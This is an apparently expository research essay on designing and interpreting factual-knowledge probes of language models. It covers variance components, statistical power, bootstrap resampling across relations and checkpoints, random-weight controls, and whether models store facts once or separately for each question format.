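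Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates the method with simulated data of three language models grading 120 pieces of writing. The texts replace the models in the formula because the aim is to rank the texts. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agree closely, with coefficients of 0.91 to 0.94. But G for a single run is only 0.74, because other models and prompts would rank the texts differently. Five runs with the same model and prompt raise G to 0.78, while four runs spread over two models and two prompts raise it to 0.88. Kishore chose the variances for the simulation, so these figures aren't evidence about real models.

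### Planning a comparison of two checkpoints

Suppose researchers want to estimate the average change between two checkpoints. They have R relations, each with T templates and F facts. In this invented example, the variance of the average change, in squared percentage points, is

36/R + 64/(RT) + 1500/(RF) + 500/(RFT)

The first term is 36, so the true change varies between relations with a standard deviation of 6 points. Within a relation, it varies between templates with a standard deviation of 8 points. The variances for facts are much larger because a single answer can only change by −100, 0 or 100 points. The four variances add up to 2,100, so about 21% of answers switch between right and wrong if the average change is small. Each variance is twice the matching interaction component in the model above, because a difference contains one effect from each checkpoint.

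With 20 relations, one template and 100 facts, the variance is 1.8 + 3.2 + 0.75 + 0.25 = 6, so the standard error is √6, or 2.45 points. The table compares this design with others. Its last column is explained below.

| Relations | Templates each | Facts each | Answers per checkpoint | Standard error | Detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 100 | 2,000 | 2.45 points | 6.9 points |
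| 20 | 1 | 200 | 4,000 | 2.35 points | 6.6 points |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 10,000 | 1.80 points | 5.0 points |
| 60 | 1 | 100 | 6,000 | 1.41 points | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 1 | 20 | 2,000 | 1.41 points | 4.0 points |

Doubling the number of facts hardly helps, because the two terms it halves make up only a sixth of the variance. Using five templates helps more, because it reduces the largest term from 3.2 to 0.64. Adding relations reduces all four terms. The last design needs no more answers than the first and has a much smaller standard error. But someone has to find 80 more relations and write a good template for each, which may take more effort than running the model.

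Researchers can get the four numbers from a pilot by analysis of variance. They record the change for every fact and template, then calculate a mean square, a measure of spread, for each source. Write V with a subscript for each component: V_R = 36, V_T = 64, V_F = 1500 and V_FT = 500. With five templates and 100 facts per relation, the mean squares would on average be:

| Mean square | Formula | Value in the example |
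|---|---|---|
| Relations | V_FT + T·V_F + F·V_T + F·T·V_R | 32,400 |
| Templates within relations | V_FT + F·V_T | 6,900 |
| Facts within relations | V_FT + T·V_F | 8,000 |
| Fact × template | V_FT | 500 |

Working upwards from the last row gives each component in turn. The component for facts is (8,000 − 500)/5 = 1,500. In a real pilot, an estimate can be negative by chance, in which case researchers usually set it to zero and report that they did.

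The example assumes that the four numbers are known exactly and would stay the same for additional relations. It also assumes that the relations, templates and facts are independent random samples, that every relation has equal weight, and that both checkpoints answer the same questions. If the 20 relations are a fixed list rather than a random sample, the first term no longer applies and the standard error of the first design falls to 2.05 points. The formula describes two particular checkpoints, so it doesn't include the variation between neighbouring checkpoints or between training runs.

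### How small a change could the study detect?

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a change of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80% power, which requires a true change of about 2.8 standard errors at the usual 5% significance level, assuming normally distributed errors. The last column of the table of designs is based on this figure.

The first design would detect a true 3-point change only 23% of the time, and the design with 60 relations would detect it 56% of the time. Reaching 80% would take about 105 relations with one template each, or 57 with five templates each. A study with 20 relations that finds no significant change therefore hasn't shown that the model stopped learning.

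For the first design, a test that treats all the facts as independent would give a standard error of √(2,100/2,000), or 1.02 points, which is too small. A gain of 3 points would look convincing at almost three of these standard errors, but it is only 1.2 of the correct ones. McNemar's test also assumes independence, so on its own it can only support a claim about similar facts with the same relations and templates.

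Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, studied statistical power for another kind of probe, a small classifier trained on a model's vectors. They repeatedly drew subsets of the test data and counted how often McNemar's test gave a significant result. On a verb-tense task, 1,024 test examples were too few to distinguish BERT reliably from GloVe, an older method with fixed word vectors, but 4,096 were enough.

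They also proposed a formula that uses the gap measured in a pilot to calculate how much training data is needed. For this comparison, it gave values from about 158,000 to 4.6 million examples, depending on the pilot, although about 16,000 were enough. A small gap measured in a pilot is very uncertain, and the formula magnifies that uncertainty. It is safer to decide in advance what size of change would matter and use the pilot only to estimate the variances.

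### Models for right-or-wrong answers

The sum of effects treats percentages as if they could rise or fall without limit. For right-or-wrong answers, a generalized linear mixed model applies the same sum to the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a right answer. "Mixed" means that the model combines fixed effects, such as two chosen checkpoints, with random effects, such as sampled facts. In lme4, a package for the programming language R, the formula could be:

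```
correct ~ checkpoint + (1 | relation) + (1 | relation:fact)
  + (1 | relation:template) + (1 | relation:fact:template)
  + (1 | relation:checkpoint) + (1 | relation:fact:checkpoint)
  + (1 | relation:template:checkpoint)
```

Each bracket gives every relation, fact or combination its own random shift. The model estimates how large these shifts typically are.

The choice of scale can create or remove an interaction. Suppose one relation improves from 50% to 60% and another from 90% to 93.1%. The first gained about three times as many percentage points, but the odds of a correct answer rose by half in both. Researchers should therefore say which scale they used and convert the main results back to percentages.

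*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends these statistical models for AI tests. It distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on all similar questions. Two AI models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second.

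NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that work, also describes two sets of reasoning questions, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. The tested models averaged about 83% on both, which hides a difference in how their results varied. When answering the same question again, the models were more consistent on the table questions, but their performance differed more from one table question to another than from one fallacy question to another.

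### Resampling whole relations

The bootstrap for sampled facts can also resample whole relations. Each new sample contains R relations drawn with replacement and keeps all of a relation's facts, templates and answers at both checkpoints together. The standard deviation of the average change across many such samples estimates its standard error without a model of the individual answers.

Resampling the facts and templates as well is unnecessary, because their effects already contribute to the differences between relations. In the first design of the worked example, the measured changes of single relations have a variance of 36 + 64 + 15 + 5 = 120, or a standard deviation of about 11 points. Dividing this by √20 gives the same 2.45 points as before. The bootstrap can't show how much of the 11 points comes from templates, so planning a better design still requires the variance components.

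With few relations, the bootstrap underestimates the standard error, by about 9% with six relations and 2.5% with 20, even before allowing for how poorly a small sample represents the wider class.

Gringras used the same approach with 2,617 test cases, keeping each case's answers together. He estimated that the question-splitting scaffold lowered safety scores by 7.3 points, with an interval from 6.4 to 8.1. Treating the answers as independent gave a slightly wider interval, from 6.3 to 8.3, because it did not account for both conditions using the same cases. Resampling relations can instead widen the interval if facts from the same relation tend to improve or decline together.

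This bootstrap does not capture shifts that affect all relations at once. Suppose each checkpoint is tuned on its own set of adaptation sentences, and the choice of set shifts scores with a standard deviation of 0.58 points, the same as the standard deviation of PubMedBERT's scores between runs. This adds 2 × 0.58², or 0.67, to the variance of the difference between the checkpoints. With 60 relations, the true standard error rises from 1.41 to 1.63 points, but the bootstrap would still give about 1.41. Tuning both checkpoints on the same sentences removes the part of the shift they share.

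### What recent studies found

No published study seems to have applied the full design, with relations, templates, facts and checkpoints, to a factual probe. Several studies have decomposed language models' scores on other tests, and their results suggest which components to expect.

The largest source of variation is often the difficulty of the test. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard with six tests. The test accounted for 43.1% of the variance in scores, the contributor who submitted the model for 8.6% and the model's architecture for 4.2%. A hard test lowers every model's score, so the variation between tests needn't change how the models rank.

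Interactions can affect how models rank, and their size depends on the kind of task. In *DEPART* (2026), a study of multilingual models, differences between models accounted for 66.7% of the variance on language-understanding tests. On reasoning tests, the interaction between model and test accounted for 46.3%. The interaction's standard deviation was about 12 points, compared with 6 for the models' overall differences, so a model's rank depended heavily on the reasoning test.

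The share of variance due to prompts varies even more. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested three models on 200 MMLU questions with four prompts. Differences between questions on the same subject contributed 72.2% of the variance of the average score, the interaction between question and model 10.5%, and all prompt effects together only 2.7%. Messing excluded a fifth prompt, which did not ask for a letter as the answer and so led to many cut-off responses. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%. Switching to the log-odds scale raised the prompts' share from 2.7% to 6.1%.

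Messing then used the components to plan how to spend a fixed number of model calls. The plan added questions first, then added prompts when the questions ran out. With larger budgets, its error was about half that of a standard design with one prompt. Asking every question three times with the same prompt produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the planned design.

*ReasonBENCH* (2025) also found that repeated runs explained only about 1% of the variance in scores on reasoning tests. Repeating an identical question therefore usually adds little information, and for a ranking probe it adds none.

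Changing the question format can affect results much more than paraphrasing the question. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down, in five formats, including a choice between two outcomes and an exchange rate between them. Of the variance that distinguished the models' preferences, 87.6% depended on the format. G was 0.051 for one format asked once and 0.348 for five formats asked five times each. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats.

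Hung also checked whether the method would find an effect of format where none existed. In simulated data with no format effect, the share averaged 27.8% and exceeded 36.5% in one of every 20 simulations. The measured share of 87.6% is far above both figures, but a share of 30% would have been consistent with no effect. Probing studies could run the same check by simulating checkpoints that respond identically to every template.

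### Too few models for a reliable coefficient

Gringras calculated G for a combined safety score from four tests and four ways of running the models, three of which used scaffolds. G was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, so wide that the scores could be almost useless for ranking models or very useful.

Such a wide interval is unsurprising because the calculation included only five models, even though the study scored 60,112 answers. A standard deviation estimated from five normally distributed values has a 95% interval from 60% to 287% of the estimate. More answers from the same five models would hardly narrow the interval. The estimate also depended on which data were included. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy test, 0.37 with a sixth model that lacked results on that test, and 0 before Gringras excluded any data.

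Gringras projected that 12 tests and eight ways of running the models would raise G to 0.51. That projection is uncertain because the variance components it relies on are uncertain, and the same would be true of any plan for a probing study based on a handful of templates or checkpoints. In Kishore's simulation, the interval for the variance between three models ran from about a quarter of the estimate to more than 50 times it.

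### Checkpoints and templates aren't random samples

Hardy and colleagues warn that many models on the leaderboard are variants of the same few base models, so treating them as independent makes the results look more precise than they are. Checkpoints from one training run are even more closely related. If the noise at neighbouring checkpoints has a correlation of 0.5, and that correlation halves with each further step, averaging ten checkpoints reduces the noise only as much as averaging about four independent ones.

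More checkpoints can't replace further training runs either. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the fine-tuning of a model, changing only the random seed. Scores on a fixed set of 1,000 questions varied about twice as much as the usual sampling error for that many questions would suggest.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) is the closest example of a design with repeated runs and checkpoints, but it comes from a different field. It examines sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal vectors into simpler parts. Chanin trained four variants with three random seeds each, saved ten snapshots per run, and divided the variance of every quality measure among variant, seed and snapshot. Only seven of the 34 measures showed differences between variants that were clearly larger than chance. On nine others, the best variant was different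 for each of the three seeds. A study of knowledge during pretraining could use the same design, although repeating the pretraining of a large model would be expensive.

When researchers pick templates by hand and keep only those with the highest scores, the variation between them is a poor guide to how much scores would vary across other reasonable wordings. If they include a faulty template, such as Messing's fifth prompt, most of the apparent variation may come from that one mistake. Kishore recommends using six to ten wordings and having two experts confirm that they mean the same thing before data collection starts.

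All the templates can share an error even when the template component is small. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate transcripts of school lessons, and compared the ratings with how much the teachers' students had learned. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the error, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Likewise, if every template for a relation relies on the same outdated answer list, a crossed design will show little variation between templates and won't reveal the problem.

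### A reporting checklist

A study that compares checkpoints should report:

- the claim it makes, including whether it concerns only the tested relations, checkpoints and training runs or a wider class
- the numbers of relations, templates, facts, checkpoints, runs and adaptation sets, and which of them are fully crossed
- how the researchers chose the relations and templates, who checked that the wordings were equivalent, and how the results change if excluded templates are put back
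- every variance component with an interval, the scale used, and any negative estimates set to zero
- the average change with its standard error, and whether the bootstrap resampled facts, relations or runs
- the smallest change that the study had an 80% chance of detecting
- the change for each relation and template, with the individual answers in a public file

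## What do stable and unstable scores show about stored knowledge?

A crossed design shows how much a score varies and where the variation comes from, but not whether the correct answers come from facts the model stored during pretraining. A model can also answer correctly by matching names or guessing likely answers, and it may do so very consistently.

### What ten draws of adaptation sentences rule out

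Meng and colleagues conclude that the knowledge Contrastive-Probe finds comes from a model's original weights and not from the sentences used to tune it. Part of their evidence is that tuning on ten different sets of sentences gave similar scores.

The adaptation sentences almost certainly didn't supply the facts. If a few sentences had supplied many of the answers, sets without them would have scored much lower. Every set could still have contained about the same number of helpful sentences, but 10,000 random sentences are too few for this to explain much. PubMedBERT answered about 1,085 questions correctly on average, so more than one sentence in ten would have had to state a tested fact.

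However, tuning on any set of sentences could produce the same general skill. The two halves of a sentence usually share a topic and often share words, so the tuning rewards a model for placing similar texts close together. Such a model can match "Magnesium Chloride may prevent ____" with "Magnesium Deficiency" without any stored knowledge of either, and it would do so equally well whichever sentences were drawn. Scores should therefore be similar across draws whether the model recalls medical facts or matches names.

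PubMedBERT's acc@1 falls only from 5.71% to 4.49% on the hard set, so shared words can't explain most of its score. But the filter for that set detects only overlapping words. One hard question is about what entecavir may prevent, and the answer is hepatitis B. The names of antiviral drugs usually end in "-vir", so a model could guess a viral disease even for a drug that never appeared in its training data.

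The differences between models are better evidence about stored knowledge than the ten draws. On the hard set, BERT scored only 0.67% after the same kind of tuning, so the tuning method alone can't explain PubMedBERT's lead. Something in PubMedBERT's original weights must contribute, which could be medical facts or better vectors for medical names.

### Models with random weights

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, tested how many facts a probe can seem to find in a model that contains none. Their method, OptiPrompt, replaces the words of a template with vectors and adjusts the vectors on up to 1,000 facts of the same relation, none of which are in LAMA. They applied it to pretrained models and to copies with random weights, and measured the share of LAMA's facts that each got right.

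| Model | Pretrained, LAMA's templates | Pretrained, OptiPrompt | Random weights, OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 30.6% | 50.8% | 19.9% |
| BERT-large | 32.2% | 52.7% | 19.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | 23.6% | 47.8% | 19.6% |
| ALBERT | 27.4% | 44.6% | 16.9% |

The random copies had no pretraining, yet three of them scored within 0.6 points of one another. Nearly all their correct answers came from predicting the most common object among the tuning facts. A word-counting classifier with no language model got 24.6% of LAMA's facts right. For example, it learned that organisations with "football" in their names usually belong to FIFA.

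Zhong and colleagues then separated the facts that such controls could predict from the rest. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that searches for effective strings of words, beat LAMA's handwritten templates by 26.7 points on the predictable facts but by only 2.4 points on the others. OptiPrompt's gains were 34.1 and 8.7 points. Most of the improvement therefore came on facts that could be predicted without a pretrained model. Youssef and colleagues likewise attribute the gains from optimised prompts either to the prompts resembling the pretraining text more closely or to their overfitting the distribution of facts.

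A probing method can score low on a model with random weights and still add information of its own. AutoPrompt scored 0% on the random copy of BERT-base, but for six relations its prompts made the pretrained model predict the most common object more than 95% of the time. The prompt "X explorers voting municipal → consecrated ____" produced "bishop" for every person. Random models are harder to tune, so subtracting their score from the pretrained model's can fail to remove some correct guesses.

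The main results for Contrastive-Probe include no random-weight control. The method avoids one of OptiPrompt's problems, because a model can't learn from its adaptation sentences which answers are common in MedLAMA. Tuning a copy of PubMedBERT with random weights on the same ten sets would show how much word matching a model can learn from the tuning alone. Zhong and colleagues also randomised only the word vectors, which leaves a model that is easier to tune.

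Another useful control would be to ask about drugs that got their names after the pretraining text was collected. Suppose PubMedBERT scored 4% on older drugs and 3% on new ones with similar names and answer types. Stored facts would then be needed to explain only about a quarter of its correct answers on the older drugs.

The study by Sindlinger and colleagues comes close to this control. Their first model answered 660 facts correctly, and their second, trained without the supporting sentences, still got about 400 of those right. The second model may have learned some of these from sentences that the researchers missed, and inferred or guessed others.

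### Answers driven by the template

To find out how much BERT-large's answers depend on the subject, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, compared LAMA with its balanced version, WikiUNI. These are averages over the 41 relations:

| | LAMA | WikiUNI |
|---|---|---|
| Facts covered by the five most common correct answers | 48.0% | 7.8% |
| Facts covered by BERT-large's five most common answers | 57.9% | 52.2% |
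| BERT-large's acc@1 | 30.4% | 16.5% |

The correct answers were far more varied in WikiUNI, but BERT-large's answers hardly changed. When Cao and colleagues hid the subject as well as the answer, as in "____ was born in ____", the distribution of BERT-large's answers still had a correlation above 0.6 with the distribution when the subject was shown, in more than half of the relations.

"Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?" describes BERT's method as guided guessing, in which the template suggests a set of likely answers and the subject moderately influences the choice. The subject clearly has some effect, since always naming the most common object would score only 1.7% on WikiUNI. Drawing new facts from LAMA's own pool wouldn't reveal the bias, because each draw would have the same skewed answers and produce a similar score.

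A template can score well even when it expresses the wrong relation. For the cities where people worked, "X used to work in Y" scored 11.0% and "X was born in Y" scored 40.3%, because the answers the second template tended to produce were closer to LAMA's. For citizenship, "X is Y citizen" scored 0% and "X returned to Y" scored 43.6%. An example from Zhong and colleagues suggests why "X is Y citizen" failed. For Jens Evensen, BERT-base answered "Danish" where LAMA expected "Norway". The adjective fits the grammar better than any country name, so we can infer almost nothing from the zero score about what BERT has learned about citizenship.

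Repeating a test with new random seeds doesn't expose this kind of bias either, because an unreliable method can be equally unreliable every time. When Zhao, Köksal and colleagues varied the seeds and solved examples, their consistency scores barely changed, although the methods they tested often contradicted one another.

### Links between pretraining text and probe

Models also differ in how much of the probe's source material was in their pretraining data. BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia, but GPT-2 wasn't. To measure the effect, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, trained both models further on 99,000 sentences. They varied the share that came from LAMA's Wikipedia passages and took the rest from web text like GPT-2's pretraining data.

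| Further training | BERT-large | GPT-2 medium | BERT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 22.6% | 16.5 points |
| Web text only | 33.1% | 22.1% | 11.0 points |
| LAMA's passages only | 42.5% | 33.1% | 9.4 points |

BERT's lead over GPT-2 shrank by more than 40% after both models were trained on LAMA's passages. These passages accompany the tested facts, so GPT-2 may have learned some of the answers directly from them. Still, the original gap is poor evidence that BERT's design is better at storing facts.

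The same study shows that a ranking can become much more stable without becoming fairer. Cao and colleagues ranked eight models on 1,000 random selections of 20 relations from LAMA. With one random template and one random name per subject, the most frequent ranking appeared in 5.5% of the selections. Averaging over several templates and names raised this to 68.5%. But the averages still use LAMA's facts, so they can consistently favour models trained on more Wikipedia text. Any two selections also shared 12.5 of their 20 relations on average, so a ranking on entirely new relations would probably be less stable.

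### When is a score a lower bound?

In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) raised accuracy on LAMA from 31.1% to 39.6% with better prompts. They called the new score a tighter lower bound on what the models know. Meng and colleagues similarly write that better tuning and prompts could keep raising the bound.

This interpretation depends on how many correct answers come from something other than stored facts:

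score = stored facts − stored facts the probe misses + correct answers without a stored fact

The score is a lower bound on stored knowledge only if lucky guesses add no more to it than missed facts take away. If a model stores 40% of the facts, the probe misses 10 points of these, and lucky guesses add 15, the score is 45%. More prompts also mean more lucky guesses, so ParaRel's share of facts answered correctly with at least one template can't be treated as a lower bound. The random-weight results show that the contribution from lucky guesses can be large.

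### One fact in six formats

Lucky guesses aside, a model's answers may be unstable for two reasons. The model may have stored a fact once but be unable to retrieve it from every question, or it may store facts in a form that works for only some kinds of question. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) argue for the second explanation in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*.

The study followed 230 facts through 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, 100 of them from the main stage of pretraining. The facts covered five relations, with 46 facts for each: capitals, official languages, the countries of landmarks, company headquarters and musicians' instruments. The model had to answer in six formats, with ten paraphrases for each. A fact counted as retrieved in a format once the correct answer's average probability, corrected for chance, exceeded 0.6. A format counted as learned once the model could retrieve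 at least a quarter of the facts in it.

If all formats drew on one store, a fact that the model can retrieve in one format should be available in every other format it has learned. For fact f and format t, this predicts

E(f, t) ≤ max( E(f, other formats), E(t) )

where E is the checkpoint at which something first appears. Suppose a model can complete a sentence about a fact from step 90,000 and learns the multiple-choice format at step 99,000. It should then answer the multiple-choice question correctly by step 99,000.

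| Format | Learned at | Facts tested | On time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the sentence | Step 70,000 | 135 | 31.9% |
| Fill in the blank | Step 70,000 | 175 | 47.4% |
| Open question | Step 85,000 | 163 | 49.7% |
| Multiple choice, four options | Step 99,000 | 148 | 72.3% |
| Choose the wrong answer, two options | Step 868,000 | 191 | 41.9% |
| True or false | After the main stage | 219 | 65.3% |

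Elhelo and colleagues could test 1,031 pairs of fact and format, and 47.9% of them didn't appear on time. The figure for a 32-billion-parameter model was 50.3%. They left out another 175 late pairs because the model had meanwhile lost the format or could no longer retrieve the fact elsewhere. Including these would raise the 47.9% to about 55%.

Some of the delays may be trivial. A fact with an average probability of 0.59 counts as missing, and a delay of one checkpoint counts the same as never appearing. The deadline also depends on the earliest success in any of the other five formats, so one lucky result can set it too early. Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.8 gave similar rates for the smaller model. For the larger model, the rate fell to 33.5% at 0.8, though there were only about two thirds as many pairs.

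### Do facts and formats interact?

A single store could also produce the delays if some formats need a stronger memory than others. Elhelo and colleagues therefore split the variation in the log-probability of the correct answer into effects of the fact, the format and their interaction. If the effects of fact and format were additive, the interaction would be zero.

| Checkpoint | Format | Fact | Interaction | Paraphrases |
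|---|---|---|---|---|
| About step 14,000 | 84% | 3% | 4% | 9% |
| End of the main stage | 60% | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| Final model | 3% | 35% | 23% | 39% |

The interaction between facts and formats was statistically significant at every checkpoint and accounted for 23% of the variance in the final model. Paraphrases within a format accounted for even more of the variance. Random differences among the ten paraphrases in each format would produce about 3.5 of the 23 percentage points even without an interaction. The analysis also has no separate term for relations, so if the true-or-false sentences for capitals were clumsy, all 46 capitals would score low in that format and the result would look like an interaction between facts and formats.

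The scale matters too, as it did for interactions between relations and checkpoints. In this invented example, each fact has a single strength and each format a single difficulty:

| | Easy format | Hard format |
|---|---|---|
| Strong fact | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| Weak fact | 95.3% | 50.0% |

The harder format lowers the log-odds by 3 for both facts, so format and fact strength don't interact on that scale. But it lowers the log-probability by 0.05 for the strong fact and 0.64 for the weak one. An interaction in log-probabilities therefore doesn't rule out a single store.

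A single strength can't explain reversals, where one fact is easier as an open question and another is easier as a true-or-false statement. Counting the reversals that exceed the differences between paraphrases would be a more direct test. The order in which facts appeared partly supports the idea of strength. Facts that the model could already complete in a sentence appeared on time in other formats in 62% to 94% of cases. Facts that it could pick from options did so in only 3% to 42% of cases, excluding the true-or-false format. Choosing an answer may require less knowledge than producing one.

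### Removing the parts that one format uses

Elhelo and colleagues also searched inside four OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, for small sets of components tied to one fact in one format. The components were neurons and attention heads, which pass information between words. A set counted only if removing it broke the answer in that format but left intact other facts in the same format and the same fact in other formats.

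The search found such sets in all four models. For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing a set lowered accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89% of the original value, and on other facts and formats by at most 8%. When the researchers replaced the country's name with meaningless letters, copying in the set's activity from the original question restored 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy. The tests used paraphrases that the search hadn't used, so the sets weren't tied to particular wordings.

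These results show that some parts of the model matter for a fact in one format and hardly at all in others. They are weaker evidence that the model stores several copies of the fact, because it could keep one shared record and use different connections to retrieve it for each format. Cutting one connection would then affect only one format, and copying its activity could restore the answer. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that components outside the sets may contribute and that they haven't counted how many sets encode a fact. They also used only facts that the models answered well in every format, so the results may not apply to facts that a model answers less reliably.

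### Facts that direct questions miss

Other studies support the view that models store many facts that they fail to produce. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, could reproduce 95% to 98% of the facts when given the preceding text. They failed to reliably recall 26% to 34% of the facts without reasoning, and 11% or 12% with reasoning.

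The definitions account for part of this gap, because a model encodes a fact if it succeeds on either of two tasks but knows it only if it answers all four other questions correctly. If a model had an independent 80% chance of success on each task and question, it would encode 96% of the facts and know only 41%. Real answers to related questions aren't independent, so the actual effect must be smaller.

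The recovery rates are more convincing. Models built for reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of facts that were encoded but not known, compared with 5% to 20% of facts that weren't encoded. The unencoded facts serve as a control for guessing, although a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related knowledge needed to guess well.

The same study found no significant difference between two styles of phrasing in 104 tests. Those tests compared distributions of scores, so answers about individual facts could still have changed between right and wrong. Popularity mattered more, as did whether the question asked for the object or the subject. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked for the object and 74% when asked for the subject. When models only had to choose among options, asking for the subject was no harder than asking for the object.

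Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models and drew up to 100 answers per question. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If c of n sampled answers are correct,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. Reasoning raised pass@k in all three models, often by more at high k, and in some cases nearly doubled it. High values of k also reward lucky guesses, but both modes had the same number of tries. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* also found that reasoning made correct answers more consistent, which more varied guessing wouldn't do.

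Gekhman and colleagues found two reasons for the improvement. First, extra computation helps even without useful content. When they replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on single answers rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Second, related facts help. Giving the model a short list of them from its own reasoning, with reasoning switched off, recovered most of the gain in pass@k. The researchers had removed statements that gave away the answer, but related facts can still narrow the choice, so the model may have inferred some of the recovered answers rather than recalled them.

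Even with reasoning, a model may not reach its highest possible score. Ma and Hewitt, in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), found that reasoning models don't by default reason in the way that works best for recall, and that further training can improve how they reason.

### One store or several?

Each view can explain much of the evidence for the other. If a model has one store, it answers correctly in a new format only later because it first has to learn to retrieve the fact from that format. Reasoning would help a model with several stores by reaching those that a direct answer doesn't use.

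Elhelo and colleagues tested the second explanation by removing components and then letting the model reason. For landmarks in Gemma-2-9B, removing a format's own components lowered direct accuracy by 20% to 72%, but accuracy with reasoning by only 12% to 30%. Removing another format's components lowered direct accuracy by at most 8%, but accuracy with reasoning by 11% to 31%. Reasoning seems to draw on components the model normally uses for other formats. The second comparison probably exaggerates this effect because it uses the most damaging of the other formats for each fact. That choice inflates the loss with reasoning more than the direct loss if answers with reasoning vary more than direct answers.

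These findings also fit a model that stores each fact once and retrieves it in different ways. Existing evidence doesn't show which account is right, but both imply that a score from one question format can miss facts the model could use in another. The difference matters more for correcting or deleting a fact, because if the stores are separate, a change that works for open questions might leave the old answer in place for true-or-false questions.

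### Reading variation by wording, relation and checkpoint

If a model gets the same facts right in every wording, it can produce them reliably in that format. Showing that it has stored them also requires evidence against guessing, such as a much lower score for a random-weight model or for facts it can't have read. A model that recalls a fact reliably may still be unable to generalize from it. Mehri and Schütze taught models an invented label for some places on each continent and tested whether they gave the same label to other places there. Recall predicted success less well than how easily a simple classifier could read the continent from the model's vectors. If a model gets a fact right in only some wordings, it can produce the answer, but the scores don't yet show whether it recalls or guesses it.

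Score differences between relations show which questions a model answers better, but not which facts it stores more of, because answers are easier to guess in some relations. With LAMA's templates, BERT-base got 85.5% of manufacturers and 62.1% of capitals right. Zhong and colleagues' word-counting classifier got 62.0% of manufacturers right but only 0.3% of facts in the one-to-one relations, which include capitals. BERT's score on capitals is therefore stronger evidence of stored facts than its higher score on manufacturers.

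A change in score between checkpoints shows that performance in the tested format has changed. OLMo-3-7B could complete sentences for at least a quarter of the facts by step 70,000, but it didn't reach that level on true-or-false statements until after the main stage of pretraining. A later rise on a true-or-false probe could therefore mean that the model had learned to judge statements about facts it already knew. Researchers need to see the rise in at least one other format that the model had already mastered before they can say it learned the facts. Similarly, if a model stops answering open questions about a fact correctly during continued pretraining but still completes the sentence correctly, it hasn't lost the fact altogether.
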